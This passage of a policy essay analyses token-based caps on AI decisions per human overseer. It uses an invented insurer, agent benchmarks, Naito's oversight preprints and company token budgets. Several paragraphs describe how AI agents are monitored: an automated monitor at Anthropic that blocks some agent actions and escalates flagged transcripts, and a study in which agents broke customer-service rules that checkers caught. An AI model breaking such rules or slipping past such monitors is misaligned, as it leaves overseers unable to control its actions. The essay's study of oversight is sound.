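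Inference per decision also depends on what counts as a decision. Bai and colleagues followed one repair by Claude Sonnet 4.5, which took 31 rounds, and in most of them the agent read a file, ran a test or changed some code. If the finished repair is the decision, the inference per decision is the total for all 31 rounds. If every action that a computer carries out without a person judging it is a decision, the same tokens cover about 31 decisions, and inference per decision is about a thirtieth as large. For the insurer, the finished repair is the natural unit because it is what changes how the claims system works, although the repaired software might then decide thousands of claims without using any tokens.

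### Moves in a board game

Board games avoid some of this ambiguity because the rules define when a player has to choose. In *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogames*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had AI agents play ten strategy games, including Splendor, Carcassonne and Brass: Birmingham. The game software showed the agent its position and the legal moves, the agent chose a move, and the software carried it out without any human looking at it. Each move therefore fits the definition of an AI-made decision.

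The main experiment had 480 three-player matches. The players were twelve combinations of a model and a harness, which is the software that gives a model its tools and manages what it rereads. Each combination played 120 times, 12 in each game. Zhang and colleagues recorded both the number of decisions each one made and the average number of tokens it used per appearance in a match, so a division gives the tokens per decision:

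tokens per decision = average tokens per appearance × 120 ÷ total decisions

For GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, running in OpenAI's Codex harness, this is 31.89 million × 120 ÷ 8,176, or about 468,000.

These totals include cached input, but Zhang and colleagues also priced each combination's use at fixed rates, which lets us calculate an upper limit on new tokens (uncached input or output). GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex cost $18.34 per appearance. At the cached rate of 40 cents per million, all 31.89 million tokens would have cost $12.76. The other $5.58 comes from the higher price of new tokens. Uncached input costs $3.60 more per million than cached input, and output costs more still, so at most 1.55 million tokens were new and at least 95% were cached. That is an average of at most about 23,000 new tokens per decision.

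The table gives the same calculations for eight of the twelve combinations. A combination's score is the average share of opponents it finished ahead of, with ties counting as half.

| Model and harness | Score | Tokens per decision | New tokens per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenCode | 75.6% | 418,000 | At most 16,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 75.4% | 468,000 | At most 23,000 |
| Qwen3.8-Max, Qwen Code | 70.2% | 1,215,000 | 98,000 to 323,000 |
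| DeepSeek V4 Pro, DSH | 60.4% | 513,000 | At most 27,000 |
| Qwen3.8-Max, OpenCode | 58.3% | 942,000 | At most 23,000 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, OpenCode | 54.2% | 986,000 | At most 19,000 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code, OpenCode | 25.2% | 371,000 | At most 21,000 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus, OpenCode | 16.0% | 979,000 | At most 63,000 |

Tokens per decision vary by a factor of 3.3 in this table, and the other four combinations fall within the same range. Kimi K2.7 Code used the fewest tokens per decision and finished second to last. Qwen3.7-Plus used more than twice as many as GPT-5.6 Sol and finished last. As with the coding agents, heavy token use did not indicate good decisions.

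The harness, meaning the software around the model, can affect token use as much as the model does. DeepSeek V4 Pro used nearly twice as many tokens per decision in OpenCode as in DSH. Qwen3.8-Max used only about 30% more in Qwen Code than in OpenCode, but the cost figures imply at least four times as many new tokens. An inspector who knew a firm's model but not its harness could misjudge the number of decisions by a factor of two when counting total tokens, and by a factor of four when counting new ones.

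Inference per decision varies less when the model and harness are fixed. Dividing GPT-5.6 Sol's cost per appearance in Codex by the median number of decisions per player in each game gives roughly 16 to 32 cents per decision, even though the games range from 18 to about 158 decisions per player. For Qwen3.8-Max in Qwen Code, the range is about 30 cents to a dollar. A firm that does one type of work with one system could therefore measure its tokens per decision on a sample and use that to estimate its number of decisions from its total tokens, perhaps to within a factor of two or three. An estimate for an industry whose firms all use different systems would be much rougher.

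Even in a game, the number of tokens per decision depends on what counts as a decision. In Brass: Birmingham, the three players take 54 turns in total, but a turn can contain several choices, and the median match had about 394 decisions. Tokens per turn would be about seven times the tokens per decision. The Splendor count covers turns and leaves out one type of extra choice.

Zhang and colleagues also entered three programs that contain no language model. One of them, a search program, chose each move by simulating up to 1,024 possible continuations of the game. It finished ahead of 44.6% of its opponents, slightly more than DeepSeek V4 Flash in DSH (42.9%) and GLM-5.2 in OpenCode (41.9%), which used about 656,000 and 877,000 tokens per decision. The comparison is approximate because the search program played separate matches, though it also faced language models. Its moves were AI-made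 decisions of similar quality, but a token meter would not have recorded them.

### The growing share of agents

Agents account for a growing share of all the tokens people use. The best public evidence comes from OpenRouter, a company that passes customers' requests to more than 400 models from many providers. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026), a study of share prices, uses OpenRouter's records and separates agentic requests from the rest. It counts a request as agentic if it ends in a tool call, meaning that the model's output is an instruction for other software.

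Requests of this kind made up a small share of tokens in 2024 and 52.2% by April 2026. Over the same period, total weekly use on OpenRouter rose from 11.4 billion tokens to 15.6 trillion. He et al., using OpenRouter's public rankings, give a higher figure of 27 trillion a week for March 2026. The level is therefore uncertain, but both sources show very rapid growth.

OpenRouter handles only about 2% of the world's tokens, and Borri and colleagues warn that developers are probably overrepresented among its customers, so the agentic share at an insurer or a hospital may be much lower. But the method may undercount agentic tokens, because the request in which an agent writes its final report does not end in a tool call and is counted as ordinary use.

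The trend means that any rate a cap uses to convert tokens into decisions would go out of date. Suppose a firm uses 2 billion tokens a day on quick judgements of 2,000 tokens each, then moves half of those tokens to agents that use 500,000 per case. It still uses 2 billion tokens a day, but the number of decisions falls from 1 million to 502,000. A regulator using the old rate would still estimate 1 million.

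Tool calls might be better to count than tokens. Every action an agent takes outside its own text goes through one, and OpenRouter's records show that a provider can tell which requests ended in one. But looking up a customer's address and paying the customer £5,000 are each one tool call, so anyone counting them would still need a list of which tools commit the firm to something.

### Triage or investigation

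The insurer's 2 billion tokens a day would cover 1 million claims if it used AI only for triage, sorting each new claim into pay, refuse or look further, at 2,000 tokens each. They would cover 4,000 claims if an agent investigated each one in full, reading the file and the photographs, comparing repair prices and checking for earlier claims, at 500,000 tokens each. Both figures for tokens per claim are invented, though the second is close to what several of the board-game agents used for a single move.

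The table compares these with the other figures, counting cached tokens in full. The last column shows how many decisions a cap of 10 million tokens per overseer per day would allow.

| Decision | Tokens | Per overseer per day |
|---|---|---|
| Credit score or fraud check | 0 | No limit |
| Moderating a 200-token post | 200 | 50,000 |
| Claim triage (invented) | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Windscreen claim settled by an agent (invented) | 31,500 | 317 |
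| Board-game move, lowest and highest | 371,000 to 1,215,000 | 27 to 8 |
| Full claim investigation (invented) | 500,000 | 20 |
| Most expensive coding problem | Over 7 million | 1 |

An overseer could spend 24 minutes on each of 20 investigations, but less than six seconds on each of 5,000 triages. The cap therefore restricts investigations, which a person could have kept up with anyway, more tightly than triages, which nobody could keep up with. The token count also does not reflect what is at stake in a claim.

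Suppose the insurer receives 50,000 claims a day. Triage for all of them takes 100 million tokens, or 5% of the allowance, and the rest is enough to investigate 3,800 claims, about 8% of the total. Investigating 10% would take 2.6 billion tokens in all, which would require 260 overseers instead of 200. If the insurer stopped investigating and let triage settle every claim, it would need only 10 overseers. A rule meant to keep the number of overseers in proportion to AI decisions would therefore let the insurer cut its overseers by 95% while AI still decided every claim, less carefully than before.

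If the cap is meant to limit how much AI work each overseer has to understand, a long investigation should use more of the allowance than a triage. An agent that works through hundreds of thousands of tokens takes many steps that a person would have to follow to answer for the result, and Kulveit and colleagues worried partly that AI work would become too large and complex to supervise. But most of an agent's tokens come from rereading the same material, which adds nothing for the overseer to read.

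The coding study also suggests that some of the deliberation a cap would discourage is wasted, since the runs that used the most tokens were no more successful than runs that used fewer. But that finding compares long runs of the same agent on the same problem, so it is not evidence that a 2,000-token triage would be as accurate as an investigation that opens the file.

Giving cached tokens a small weight would reduce the bias. If 95% of the investigation's tokens are cached, as they were for GPT-5.6 Sol in the board games, and each cached token counts as a tenth of a token, an investigation uses 72,500 units of the allowance instead of 500,000. The insurer could then run about 27,600 investigations a day. An investigation would still use about 36 times as much of the allowance as a triage, down from 250 times.

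A cap would also discourage firms from using AI to check other AI, because checking uses many tokens. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. Adding stages for planning and for checking each action before it took effect multiplied token use by 2.0 to 2.8. A checked investigation would then take 1 million to 1.4 million tokens, and the insurer could run only 1,400 to 2,000 investigations a day instead of 4,000. In that study, which used two fairly small models, the checks often blocked actions that broke the rules, but the agents seldom went on to finish the task without breaking the rules.

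A regulator could exclude calls that check claims from the count. But the meter records them the same way as calls that decide claims, so the insurer would have to label its own calls, as platforms label their own moderation decisions for the DSA database.

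## Setting the allowance for each overseer

The insurer's allowance of 10 million tokens per overseer per day is an invented figure, but a regulator would have to justify the figure it set. The regulator would first have to decide who counts as an overseer.

### Who counts as an overseer

Liability law does not by itself make any individual overseer accountable. Naito (2026), in *The Supervision Paradox*, notes that no major jurisdiction treats an AI system as a legal person, so responsibility for the damage it does falls on a human or a company. If the insurer's model wrongly refuses a thousand claims, the company can pay compensation without any employee being held responsible for the model. A cap per overseer would therefore need its own test of who counts as an overseer.

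The test should cover authority and time. An overseer needs the power to stop the system or reverse its decisions, and enough working hours to follow what it does. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, includes both in a formula for how much work an institution such as a patent office can examine in a year:

annual capacity = examiners with official authority × load one examiner can process per hour × annual working hours

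Counting overseers by hours worked instead of by headcount can change the allowance a lot. If 100 of the insurer's 200 overseers work full-time on oversight and the other 100 spend one day a week on it, the firm has the equivalent of 120 full-time overseers. Its allowance falls from 2 billion tokens a day to 1.2 billion.

One person can reasonably be responsible for several systems. A claims manager might oversee both the model that sorts claims and the agent that investigates them, and understand each better as a result. But the allowance has to be set per person. If the insurer counted every pairing of a person with a system, a manager named for five systems would get 50 million tokens a day instead of 10 million. The same manager could also be listed at several companies in a group, which a regulator would notice only with a shared register and identity checks. The rule should also assign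 every decision to one person, because when ten managers are all responsible for the same claims, each can assume that another has checked them.

The easiest way round the rule is to name more overseers. Suppose the insurer also employs 800 call-centre staff and adds a line to their contracts that makes each of them an overseer. Its allowance would rise from 2 billion tokens a day to 10 billion without any change to its claims systems. Naito calls such people a "moral crumple zone", a term from Elish (2019). They take the blame for a system they don't control, as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash. A cap per overseer would give firms a reason to appoint more people to this role.

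To keep oversight real, Naito proposes banning batch approvals, tying each approval to a verified person and requiring a minimum time between approvals. With a three-minute minimum, for example, nobody could approve more than 160 cases in eight hours. These measures only work where a person approves each case. When an AI's decision takes effect before anyone has judged it, an inspector would need other evidence of oversight, such as recorded oversight hours, access to the system's logs, and cases in which the overseer stopped something. An overseer who has never stopped anything may just have a good system, so the regulator could also plant faulty decisions and see who notices. Personal liability would also discourage companies from padding the number of overseers, because call-centre staff would think harder before they signed.

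### What a person can read in a day

One basis for the allowance is how much AI work a person can follow. In 2025 Epoch AI converted tokens into human workdays to estimate how many workers OpenAI's chips could stand in for. It assumed people think at about 380 words a minute, which comes to about 182,000 words, or roughly 240,000 tokens, over eight hours.

Epoch AI then estimated how many tokens OpenAI produced a day. The company seemed to have the equivalent of about 480,000 H100 chips for inference, enough for around 10^25 FLOP a day, and GPT-5 probably needed 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token. That gave 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. A separate calculation from the number of ChatGPT messages gave about 20 trillion, and Epoch AI settled on a median of 19 trillion. Dividing that by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers.

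That division treats a GPT-5 token as equal to a token of human thought. Epoch AI doubted this, so it made a second conversion using tests by METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour human workday corresponds to 800,000 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI's output corresponds to that of 2.4 million to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two approaches and got a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

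The two conversions would support different rules. The 240,000 tokens are a rough estimate of how much text a person can take in, which limits what an overseer can check. The 800,000 to 8 million tokens are an estimate of how much AI work replaces a day of human work. That range would suit a rule letting each overseer supervise ten "digital workers", as a manager might supervise ten people, which would allow 8 to 80 million tokens a day. The insurer's 10 million tokens equal about 42 workers on the reading-speed conversion and 1 to 13 on the other.

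Worker equivalents are a poor basis for a legal limit. The number of tokens that equals one worker depends on the task, as Epoch AI acknowledges, and GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than the equivalent of a person's thinking during the same work. The comparison with a manager's staff is also misleading, because ten employees tend to make different mistakes and some of them will speak up when an instruction looks wrong, while ten copies of one model can all make the same mistake at the same time.

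Reading capacity relates more directly to oversight, but 240,000 tokens a day is too high. It leaves no time to open an old file or phone a policyholder, and overseers' attention fades. Naito cites a 1993 experiment in which people monitoring a highly reliable automated system became complacent within 20 minutes. If overseers spend half of each day reading, they can read 120,000 tokens. The insurer's windscreen claim contains 9,000 new tokens (uncached input and output), which take 18 minutes to read, so an overseer could read 13 such claims a day. The real number might be higher, because much of each claim consists of standing instructions that an overseer already knows.

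The allowance also depends on how much of the AI's work someone has to read:

allowance = tokens an overseer can read in a day ÷ share that someone must read

An overseer who has to read every token gets 120,000 tokens a day, and one who has to read a tenth of them gets 1.2 million. If the insurer's 10 million tokens were all new, each overseer could read 1.2% of them.

The right share of cases to read depends on the purpose of reading them. If the purpose is to notice that a system has gone wrong, the number of cases read matters and the share hardly does. Someone who reads 300 claims picked at random has a 95% chance of seeing at least one mistake if the system gets 1% of claims wrong, whether the insurer settled 3,000 claims or 3 million. Checking for this purpose would put no limit on the number of AI decisions. The share matters if the purpose is to correct individual mistakes, since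 reading a tenth of the claims leaves nine in ten mistakes in place. It also matters if people are supposed to keep a real part in the decisions, which is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues worry about.

### Naito's argument for limiting output

Naito's two preprints, neither peer-reviewed, propose limiting AI output to what human reviewers can process in fields such as medicine and the courts, where mistakes can do serious harm and no formal test can show whether an output is right. *The Supervision Paradox* argues that competition will keep raising AI output until it eventually exceeds what people can scrutinise. Because legal responsibility will stay with people and their capacity for scrutiny has a fixed biological limit, the paper concludes that policy can only act on output.

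Naito argues that better models would not solve the problem. In his example, a drug regulator that wrongly approves 0.1% of 1,000 applications a year makes one mistake a year. If AI raises the number of applications to 100,000 and cuts the error rate to 0.01%, the regulator makes ten. The example leaves out the benefits, though, since a hundred times as many applications would presumably include many more useful drugs. His real case is the Japan Patent Office, where filings reached about 82,000 in December 2025, roughly 2.7 times the previous month's number, a jump he attributes to AI drafting tools.

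*Flow-by-Flow* refines the argument by measuring the load on reviewers instead of the number of outputs:

V × L ≤ C_max

V is the number of AI outputs in a given time, L is the mental load of handling each one, and C_max is the most load the reviewers can process in that time. Naito divides L into triage (identifying what kind of statement the output is), judgement (deciding whether it is right) and response (acting on it). He argues that greater accuracy can reduce only the judgement load. At the insurer, response would add little load for most claims because the payment system sends the money automatically.

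Naito would estimate L by counting formal features, such as the number of claims, words and citations in a patent application, because reading each output is the work he wants to limit. He divides each count by the typical value for the field and multiplies the results, so an application with twice the usual figure on all three scores eight. He uses several features because a limit on one encourages applicants to increase the others. A token allowance limits only one feature, so a score that also included the number of decisions and the money at stake would be harder to evade.

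Neither preprint gives a value for C_max in any field, though Naito suggests that institutions look in their own records for the volume of work at which reviewers' errors start to rise, and set the limit somewhat below it. The insurer could find that volume by experiment, giving overseers different workloads for a month and planting errors in the files. The workload at which they began to miss more errors would be better evidence for an allowance than any general figure for reading speed.

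*Flow-by-Flow* also includes a simulation, in which the multi-feature score did best in 90.8% of 1,000 runs. Each run draws values at random from set ranges, follows an institution for up to 30 years and records when the load first exceeds its capacity. The number of outputs grows by 10% to 27% a year and the load of each by 10% to 40%. Naito compares three strategies:

| Strategy | Yearly growth in capacity, as a share of its starting value | Share of runs in which it did best |
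|---|---|---|
| More and better supervision only | 10% to 20% | 1.6% |
| Supervision plus a simple limit on submissions | 5% to 13% | 7.6% |
| Supervision plus the multi-feature score | 2% to 8% | 90.8% |

Naito assumes that running the limits uses part of the supervision budget, so capacity grows more slowly under the two strategies that limit output. In return, the multi-feature score initially reduces the load by 50% to 95%, but the effect fades to nothing over 5 to 50 years.

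Much of the result follows from these ranges. Under supervision alone, capacity grows by a fixed amount each year while the load compounds by at least 21% a year, so it always overtakes capacity eventually. In the most favourable case the ranges allow, the institution starts with 90% of its capacity idle, the load grows as slowly as possible and capacity as fast as possible, but the load still exceeds capacity in the 21st year. With values in the middle of each range, it does so in the fifth year.

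So the simulation's results mostly reflect how long the score holds the load down, and Naito chose the ranges for that himself. He writes that they have "no empirical anchor", because nobody has put the design into practice. A limit that he assumes will work well for years does better than strategies without one, but the simulation cannot show whether it would work.

Naito says that 90.8% is not a forecast, and that he wanted to see whether the ranking holds under wide uncertainty. He also argues that anyone who calls his parameters unrealistic has to assume that AI stops improving or that people stop adopting it. That may be fair for the growth in output, which he bases on a study of more than two million academic preprints, but not for the strength of an untested scoring system. He concedes that the growth in load per output is more a prediction than an observation.

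His argument fits an insurer less well than a patent office. He thinks limits are most needed where anyone can submit work, because volume can then grow indefinitely. Where a fixed group of professionals uses AI on a limited number of cases, he expects the load to level off, and better supervision may be enough. The number of claims an insurer receives depends mainly on how many policyholders have accidents. But claimants can use AI to file more and longer claims, and nothing limits how much inference the insurer spends on each.

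### Starting from present use

A regulator could instead set the allowance near the amount of AI that firms already run per overseer. Some of the most detailed public figures come from Anthropic, which released them in September 2026. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's most-used internal platform at any one time in August. An automated monitor checks every action before it happens, and it blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion agent decisions that Anthropic analysed from that month. Another automated system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of those reach a person.

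The number of staff who supervise these agents appears not to be public, so the ratio of agents to overseers is unknown. If 3,000 people shared the job, each would be responsible for 10 agents and about 11,000 decisions a day. With 300 people, it would be 100 agents and about 110,000 decisions each. Each decision is a single action by an agent, so it is smaller than a decision on an insurance claim. Staff presumably also see the agents' work when they use it, which the 50 weekly cases leave out. Even so, an allowance based on Anthropic's practice would let AI do most of the checking of AI.

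OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) shows how quickly such a baseline goes out of date. Between November 2025 and June 2026, median output tokens among active users of its Codex agent rose 56-fold in the company's research department, 32-fold in customer support and 13-fold in legal. An allowance set at the legal department's November median would have covered a thirteenth of its June median. By then, users at the 99th percentile were running more than 60 hours of agent work a day across several agents at once. That is over seven hours of work for each hour of an eight-hour day, far more than anyone can watch as it happens. OpenAI sells these agents and its staff are unusually keen users, so an insurer's use would probably grow more slowly.

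Basing the allowance on present use would give the most to firms that have already delegated the most to AI, and firms that hear of the rule early could increase their use before measurement begins. Such a baseline also doesn't show that present use is acceptable. Companies' own limits on staff token use could serve as another baseline, although firms set those mainly to control costs.

### Tiers by type of use

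The allowance could also vary with the stakes of a decision. Naito cites Bignami and colleagues (2025), who argue that human oversight of high-risk clinical AI should vary with the risk because nobody can review every output. The reading formula allows this if each type of decision has its own share. The table uses invented shares and assumes an overseer reads 120,000 tokens a day.

| Decision | Share an overseer must read | Allowance per overseer per day | Claims of 9,000 new tokens |
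|---|---|---|---|
| Payment under £1,000 | 2% | 6 million tokens | 667 |
| Larger payment | 10% | 1.2 million tokens | 133 |
| Refusal | All | 120,000 tokens | 13 |

The rows share one reading budget. An overseer who divides the day equally among them gets a third of each allowance.

Under the single cap, the insurer could let triage settle all 50,000 daily claims and keep only 10 overseers. Tiers would narrow this loophole. If triage refused 5% of claims, overseers would have to read 2,500 refusals of 2,000 tokens each, which would take about 42 people even before they looked at any payments. The insurer might then prefer to have a person judge each refusal before it goes out, and the AI would no longer be making that decision.

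A regulator could also draw tiers by how much the AI does alone. Anthropic rates its research work on a scale developed by Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, with no AI involved, to AL5, with no human involved. At AL3 the AI does large parts of the work under close direction. At AL4 it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports that 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development had reached AL4 by August and that more than 90% was at AL3 or above, so a cap starting at AL3 would cover far more of this work than one starting at AL4. Anthropic made the ratings from its own internal records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, and a regulator would usually have to rely on a firm's description of itself too. A firm would have a reason to rate its work below the cap's threshold, just as the insurer would have a reason to label a difficult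 claim as routine.

### The insurer's allowance by two methods

Suppose the insurer now triages 50,000 claims a day at 2,000 new tokens each and investigates 5,000 of them at 25,000 new tokens each. With these invented figures, it uses 225 million new tokens a day, or about 1.1 million for each of its 200 overseers. The table compares this with the allowances based on reading capacity.

| Basis | Per overseer per day | Whole firm per day |
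|---|---|---|
| Overseers read everything | 120,000 | 24 million |
| Overseers read a tenth | 1.2 million | 240 million |
| Overseers read a hundredth | 12 million | 2.4 billion |
| Present use | 1.1 million | 225 million |
| Present use after growing 13-fold | 14.6 million | 2.9 billion |

If overseers must read everything, the allowances from the two methods differ by a factor of about nine, and the insurer would need 1,875 overseers for the work it does now. The methods agree if overseers must read a little over a tenth. If they must read only a hundredth, reading capacity permits more than ten times the present use. The allowance in the last row, which applies the growth in OpenAI's legal department, is about 120 times the one in the first. No calculation can determine which row is right, because the required share is a policy choice and present use reflects what the firm has already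 decided to delegate.

### Cap, tripwire or reporting duty

Because the estimates differ so much, a regulator should expect its first number to be wrong. How much the error matters depends on whether the rule forbids use above the number, triggers a review, or only requires firms to report their use.

| Design | Number ten times too low | Number ten times too high |
|---|---|---|
| Hard cap | Firms stop useful work, hire overseers or pad the list | Nothing changes, and firms can point to their compliance |
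| Tripwire | Firms and inspectors waste time on reviews | The regulator hears of heavy use late |
| Reporting duty | No limit to set, though small firms may need an exemption | No limit to set |

Setting the wrong figure does the most damage under a hard cap. If the right figure were 1.2 million tokens and the regulator chose 120,000, the insurer would have to return about nine tenths of its AI work to people or find 1,675 more overseers. If the same figure were a tripwire, the insurer would only have to explain itself to an inspector. But inspectors swamped with routine reports may miss an important one.

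A reporting duty would require each firm to state how many tokens it uses, how many overseers it has, how many hours they spend on oversight, and roughly how many decisions its AI makes. It would restrain no one but would produce the industry-wide figures needed to set a tripwire or cap. The argument for going further comes from Kulveit and colleagues' account of competition. If firms delegate because their rivals do, publishing the figures does not make it easier for any one firm to hold back, whereas a cap binds them all.

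Naito describes something between a cap and a tripwire. Applications over his limit still go through, but the applicant has to wait in person at an office for a time proportional to the excess. With a base wait of two hours, an application scoring eight times the limit would mean a sixteen-hour wait. He admits this would be hard on disabled applicants and people in remote regions. An insurer over its allowance could instead earn more tokens by having a senior manager read an extra sample of cases, so that the excess would require human attention as well as money.

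The levels can also be far apart, as in Aguirre's proposal, where reporting begins at a hundredth of the cap. A regulator might start with only a reporting duty, then after a year add a tripwire at 1.2 million new tokens per overseer per day and a cap at 12 million. The insurer, at 1.1 million, would reach the tripwire if its use per overseer grew by 7%. It would reach the cap if that use grew about elevenfold, as use in OpenAI's legal department did within seven months.

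## What company limits on employees' token use have shown

No regulator has tried capping AI use per person, but in 2026 many large companies limited how much each employee could spend on AI to control costs. A few months earlier, some of them had been urging staff to use as many tokens as they could, so there is evidence of how people behave both when a high token count earns praise and when it uses up a budget.

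### Leaderboards

An employee at Meta built "Claudeonomics", a ranking of the company's 250 heaviest AI users, who could earn badges such as "Token Legend". *Meta launches AI leaderboard to track employees, then shuts it down*, a People Matters article based on reporting by The Information, reports that Meta's staff used about 60 trillion tokens in 30 days and that the top user used 281 billion. That user averaged 9.4 billion tokens a day, more than four times the insurer's hypothetical allowance for all 200 overseers.

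Some of this use served no purpose. Clubic's *Chez Meta, les employés préféraient l'IA d'un concurrent* describes employees who left agents running idle for hours to climb the ranking. Huang, Brookhart and Patel (2026) give a similar account in *TokenBudgeting*, a study of corporate AI budgets by the research firm SemiAnalysis. Neither source estimates how many of the 60 trillion tokens were wasted. Meta closed the ranking in April, two days after the press reported on it, and gave leaked data as the reason.

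A group of Amazon employees informally built a similar ranking, KiroRank. Some staff had agents do pointless tasks to raise their scores, which also raised the company's cloud costs, according to The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*, citing the Financial Times. Amazon shut the ranking down in May. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI," as quoted in Mint's *Amazon tells staff to stop using AI just to use AI*. The company now tracks "normalized deployments", which The Decoder explains as useful AI-generated code. In October, Amazon was still warning engineers against treating token use as a performance target, according to Tech Times UK's *Amazon Warns Engineers Against 'Tokenmaxxing' as AI Usage Targets Risk Backfiring* (2026).

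The problem at Meta and Amazon was that idle agents used tokens without making any decisions. Nobody has suggested that the meters were wrong. A firm under a cap would normally have no reason to waste tokens this way, unless the regulator was about to base allowances on current use.

### The limits companies set

*After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Uber had also ranked its software engineers by AI use, and that by April 2026 it had spent its AI budget for the year. In June, *Uber caps staff use of AI coding tools after blowing its budget* (Lung, 2026) reported that the company now limited every employee to $1,500 a month for each AI coding tool, such as Cursor or Anthropic's Claude Code. A spokesperson confirmed the figure. Spending on one tool doesn't count against another, so an engineer who uses two can spend $3,000 a month. Several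 later accounts omit this detail and give the limit as $1,500 per employee. Staff can track their spending on a dashboard and ask permission to exceed the limit.

Walmart's limit is closer in form to a token cap, because the company gives each employee a set number of tokens for Code Puppy, an agent it built for office tasks such as spreadsheets. Kang, in *Walmart caps usage of an AI tool for employees after high demand*, cites unnamed people for this and does not give the number. Use was previously unlimited. Walmart's staff also have Claude and ChatGPT, but it is unclear whether those are limited.

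In *Apple lowers internal AI usage budgets in move to reduce spending*, a November report that also relies on unnamed sources, Gurman wrote that Apple had cut the daily limit for some engineers from $300 to $200 in October. Apple was considering a $100 limit for some engineering teams. Many groups outside engineering already had a $100 limit, which might fall to $25 for some. Apple declined to comment.

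Tesla told staff in July that it would cap their AI spending at $200 a week, according to *Apple Is Reportedly Slashing AI Budgets. Here’s Why Employees Are Worried* (Shibu, 2026). *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) lists AT&T among the companies with caps. Accenture has a looser arrangement, in which it pays centrally for $29 of Claude use per employee per month and charges anything above that to the project or team, according to Business Today.

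Huang and colleagues spoke to more than 50 corporate customers and found that most imposed a hard cap, but the amounts varied. A large US aerospace and defence manufacturer allowed $250 a month and a pharmaceutical company $500, while Workday and Stripe allowed about $2,000. Some firms varied the amount by role. A cybersecurity company set $800 a month for junior staff and $1,600 to $4,000 for senior staff. These were soft limits, so a manager talks to anyone who exceeds them, but nobody loses access. A large US airline gave each project a token budget based on its expected revenue.

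Other firms set no limit. Gergely interviewed people at 15 businesses for *The Pulse*, and about half were letting spending rise while they tried to measure what it achieved. In finance, Huang and colleagues found that staff at many firms had so few AI tools that cost wasn't a concern.

These limits are in dollars, so comparing them with the insurer's allowance requires a rough conversion to tokens. In the board games, GPT-5.6 Sol cost about 58 cents per million tokens, including cached input. The table applies that price to every firm and assumes 21 working days a month.

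| Employer | Limit per employee | Per working day | Tokens per working day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer (invented) | 10 million tokens a day | $5.75 | 10 million |
| Aerospace manufacturer | $250 a month | $12 | 21 million |
| Tesla | $200 a week | $40 | 70 million |
| Uber | $1,500 a month per coding tool | $71 | 124 million per tool |
| Workday and Stripe | About $2,000 a month | $95 | 166 million |
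| Apple, some engineers | $200 a day | $200 | 348 million |

Token counts depend on the model and on how much of the input is cached, so the last column could easily be off by several times. Even so, the insurer's allowance, at about $120 a month, is below every company limit in the table. At most 5% of the tokens in the board games were new. At that rate, the aerospace manufacturer's limit would allow up to a million new tokens a day, about eight times the 120,000 an overseer could read in half a day. The companies weren't trying to match what a person can read, so their limits don't show how much one person can oversee.

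The aerospace manufacturer had one motive besides cost. Its managers believed that larger budgets would lead staff to automate tasks that people should keep doing, such as writing emails. Huang and colleagues call this view naive and expect email to become more automated anyway. Of all these companies' motives, the managers' concern was the closest to the purpose of a cap per overseer.

### How employees responded

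Most employees hardly noticed the limits because they used far less than they were allowed. Huang and colleagues heard this from many organisations, and some Apple employees said the same of the old $300 limit. Heavy users ran out quickly. Some at the aerospace manufacturer spent their $250 in four days, and an executive at a finance company of about 2,000 people told Gergely that staff used up $100 limits in three to five working days. A daily limit like Apple's prevents such bursts of spending.

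Some heavy users moved work to tools the budget didn't cover. Companies with a Microsoft 365 enterprise subscription get unlimited use of Microsoft's standard Copilot chatbot, which doesn't count against an employee's monthly budget. Staff drafted and summarised ideas in Copilot, then used metered tokens on Claude or Codex for the rest. Metered use would have dropped as a result, though the total amount of AI work might not have.

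Others moved to cheaper models, though usually the company made the change. A travel company with 1,500 staff switched its default from Anthropic's Opus to Sonnet, which is cheaper and less capable, so anyone who wanted Opus had to select it. A software company told Gergely that changing its default model had cut costs by 30%. One online retailer instead forbade developers to write code with anything below Opus 4.7, because a small error in a live system could lead to hours of work. Switching to a cheaper model makes a dollar budget last longer, but not necessarily a token allowance.

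A limit can also lead employees to stop using AI for some tasks. At the advertising agency Roast, which has capped tokens since March, some staff stopped using it for repetitive tasks that ordinary software might do better, according to the agency's head of innovation in Digiday's *The case for and against AI token capping*. That saves money, but a token meter would not record any decisions the software made.

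Many employees asked for more. Uber, Apple and the aerospace manufacturer each have a process for exceptions, though the manufacturer did not at first. At PMG, an agency with a limit of $50 a day, anyone who reaches it more than once can get a larger budget or advice on other models. At Brainlabs, another agency, staff who reach their limit show their output to a department head, who moves them up a tier if the work is good. This is the closest of these arrangements to a tripwire, since heavy use leads a person to look at what the AI produced. But department heads judge whether the work was worth the money, and they have reason to approve work that helps their department. Under a legal cap, someone outside the firm would have to decide on exceptions.

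### Uber's figures and the rest of the evidence

Uber has published the most detail about what happened after it introduced limits. Medisetty (2026) reports in *Running a Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale*, a post on the company's engineering blog, that weekly requests from its agents rose 9.4-fold between February and mid-August. Total spending also rose overall from February, but was roughly stable from April. With the model held constant, the cost per 1,000 requests was almost 34% below its peak, and the cost per session was 52% below its peak in June.

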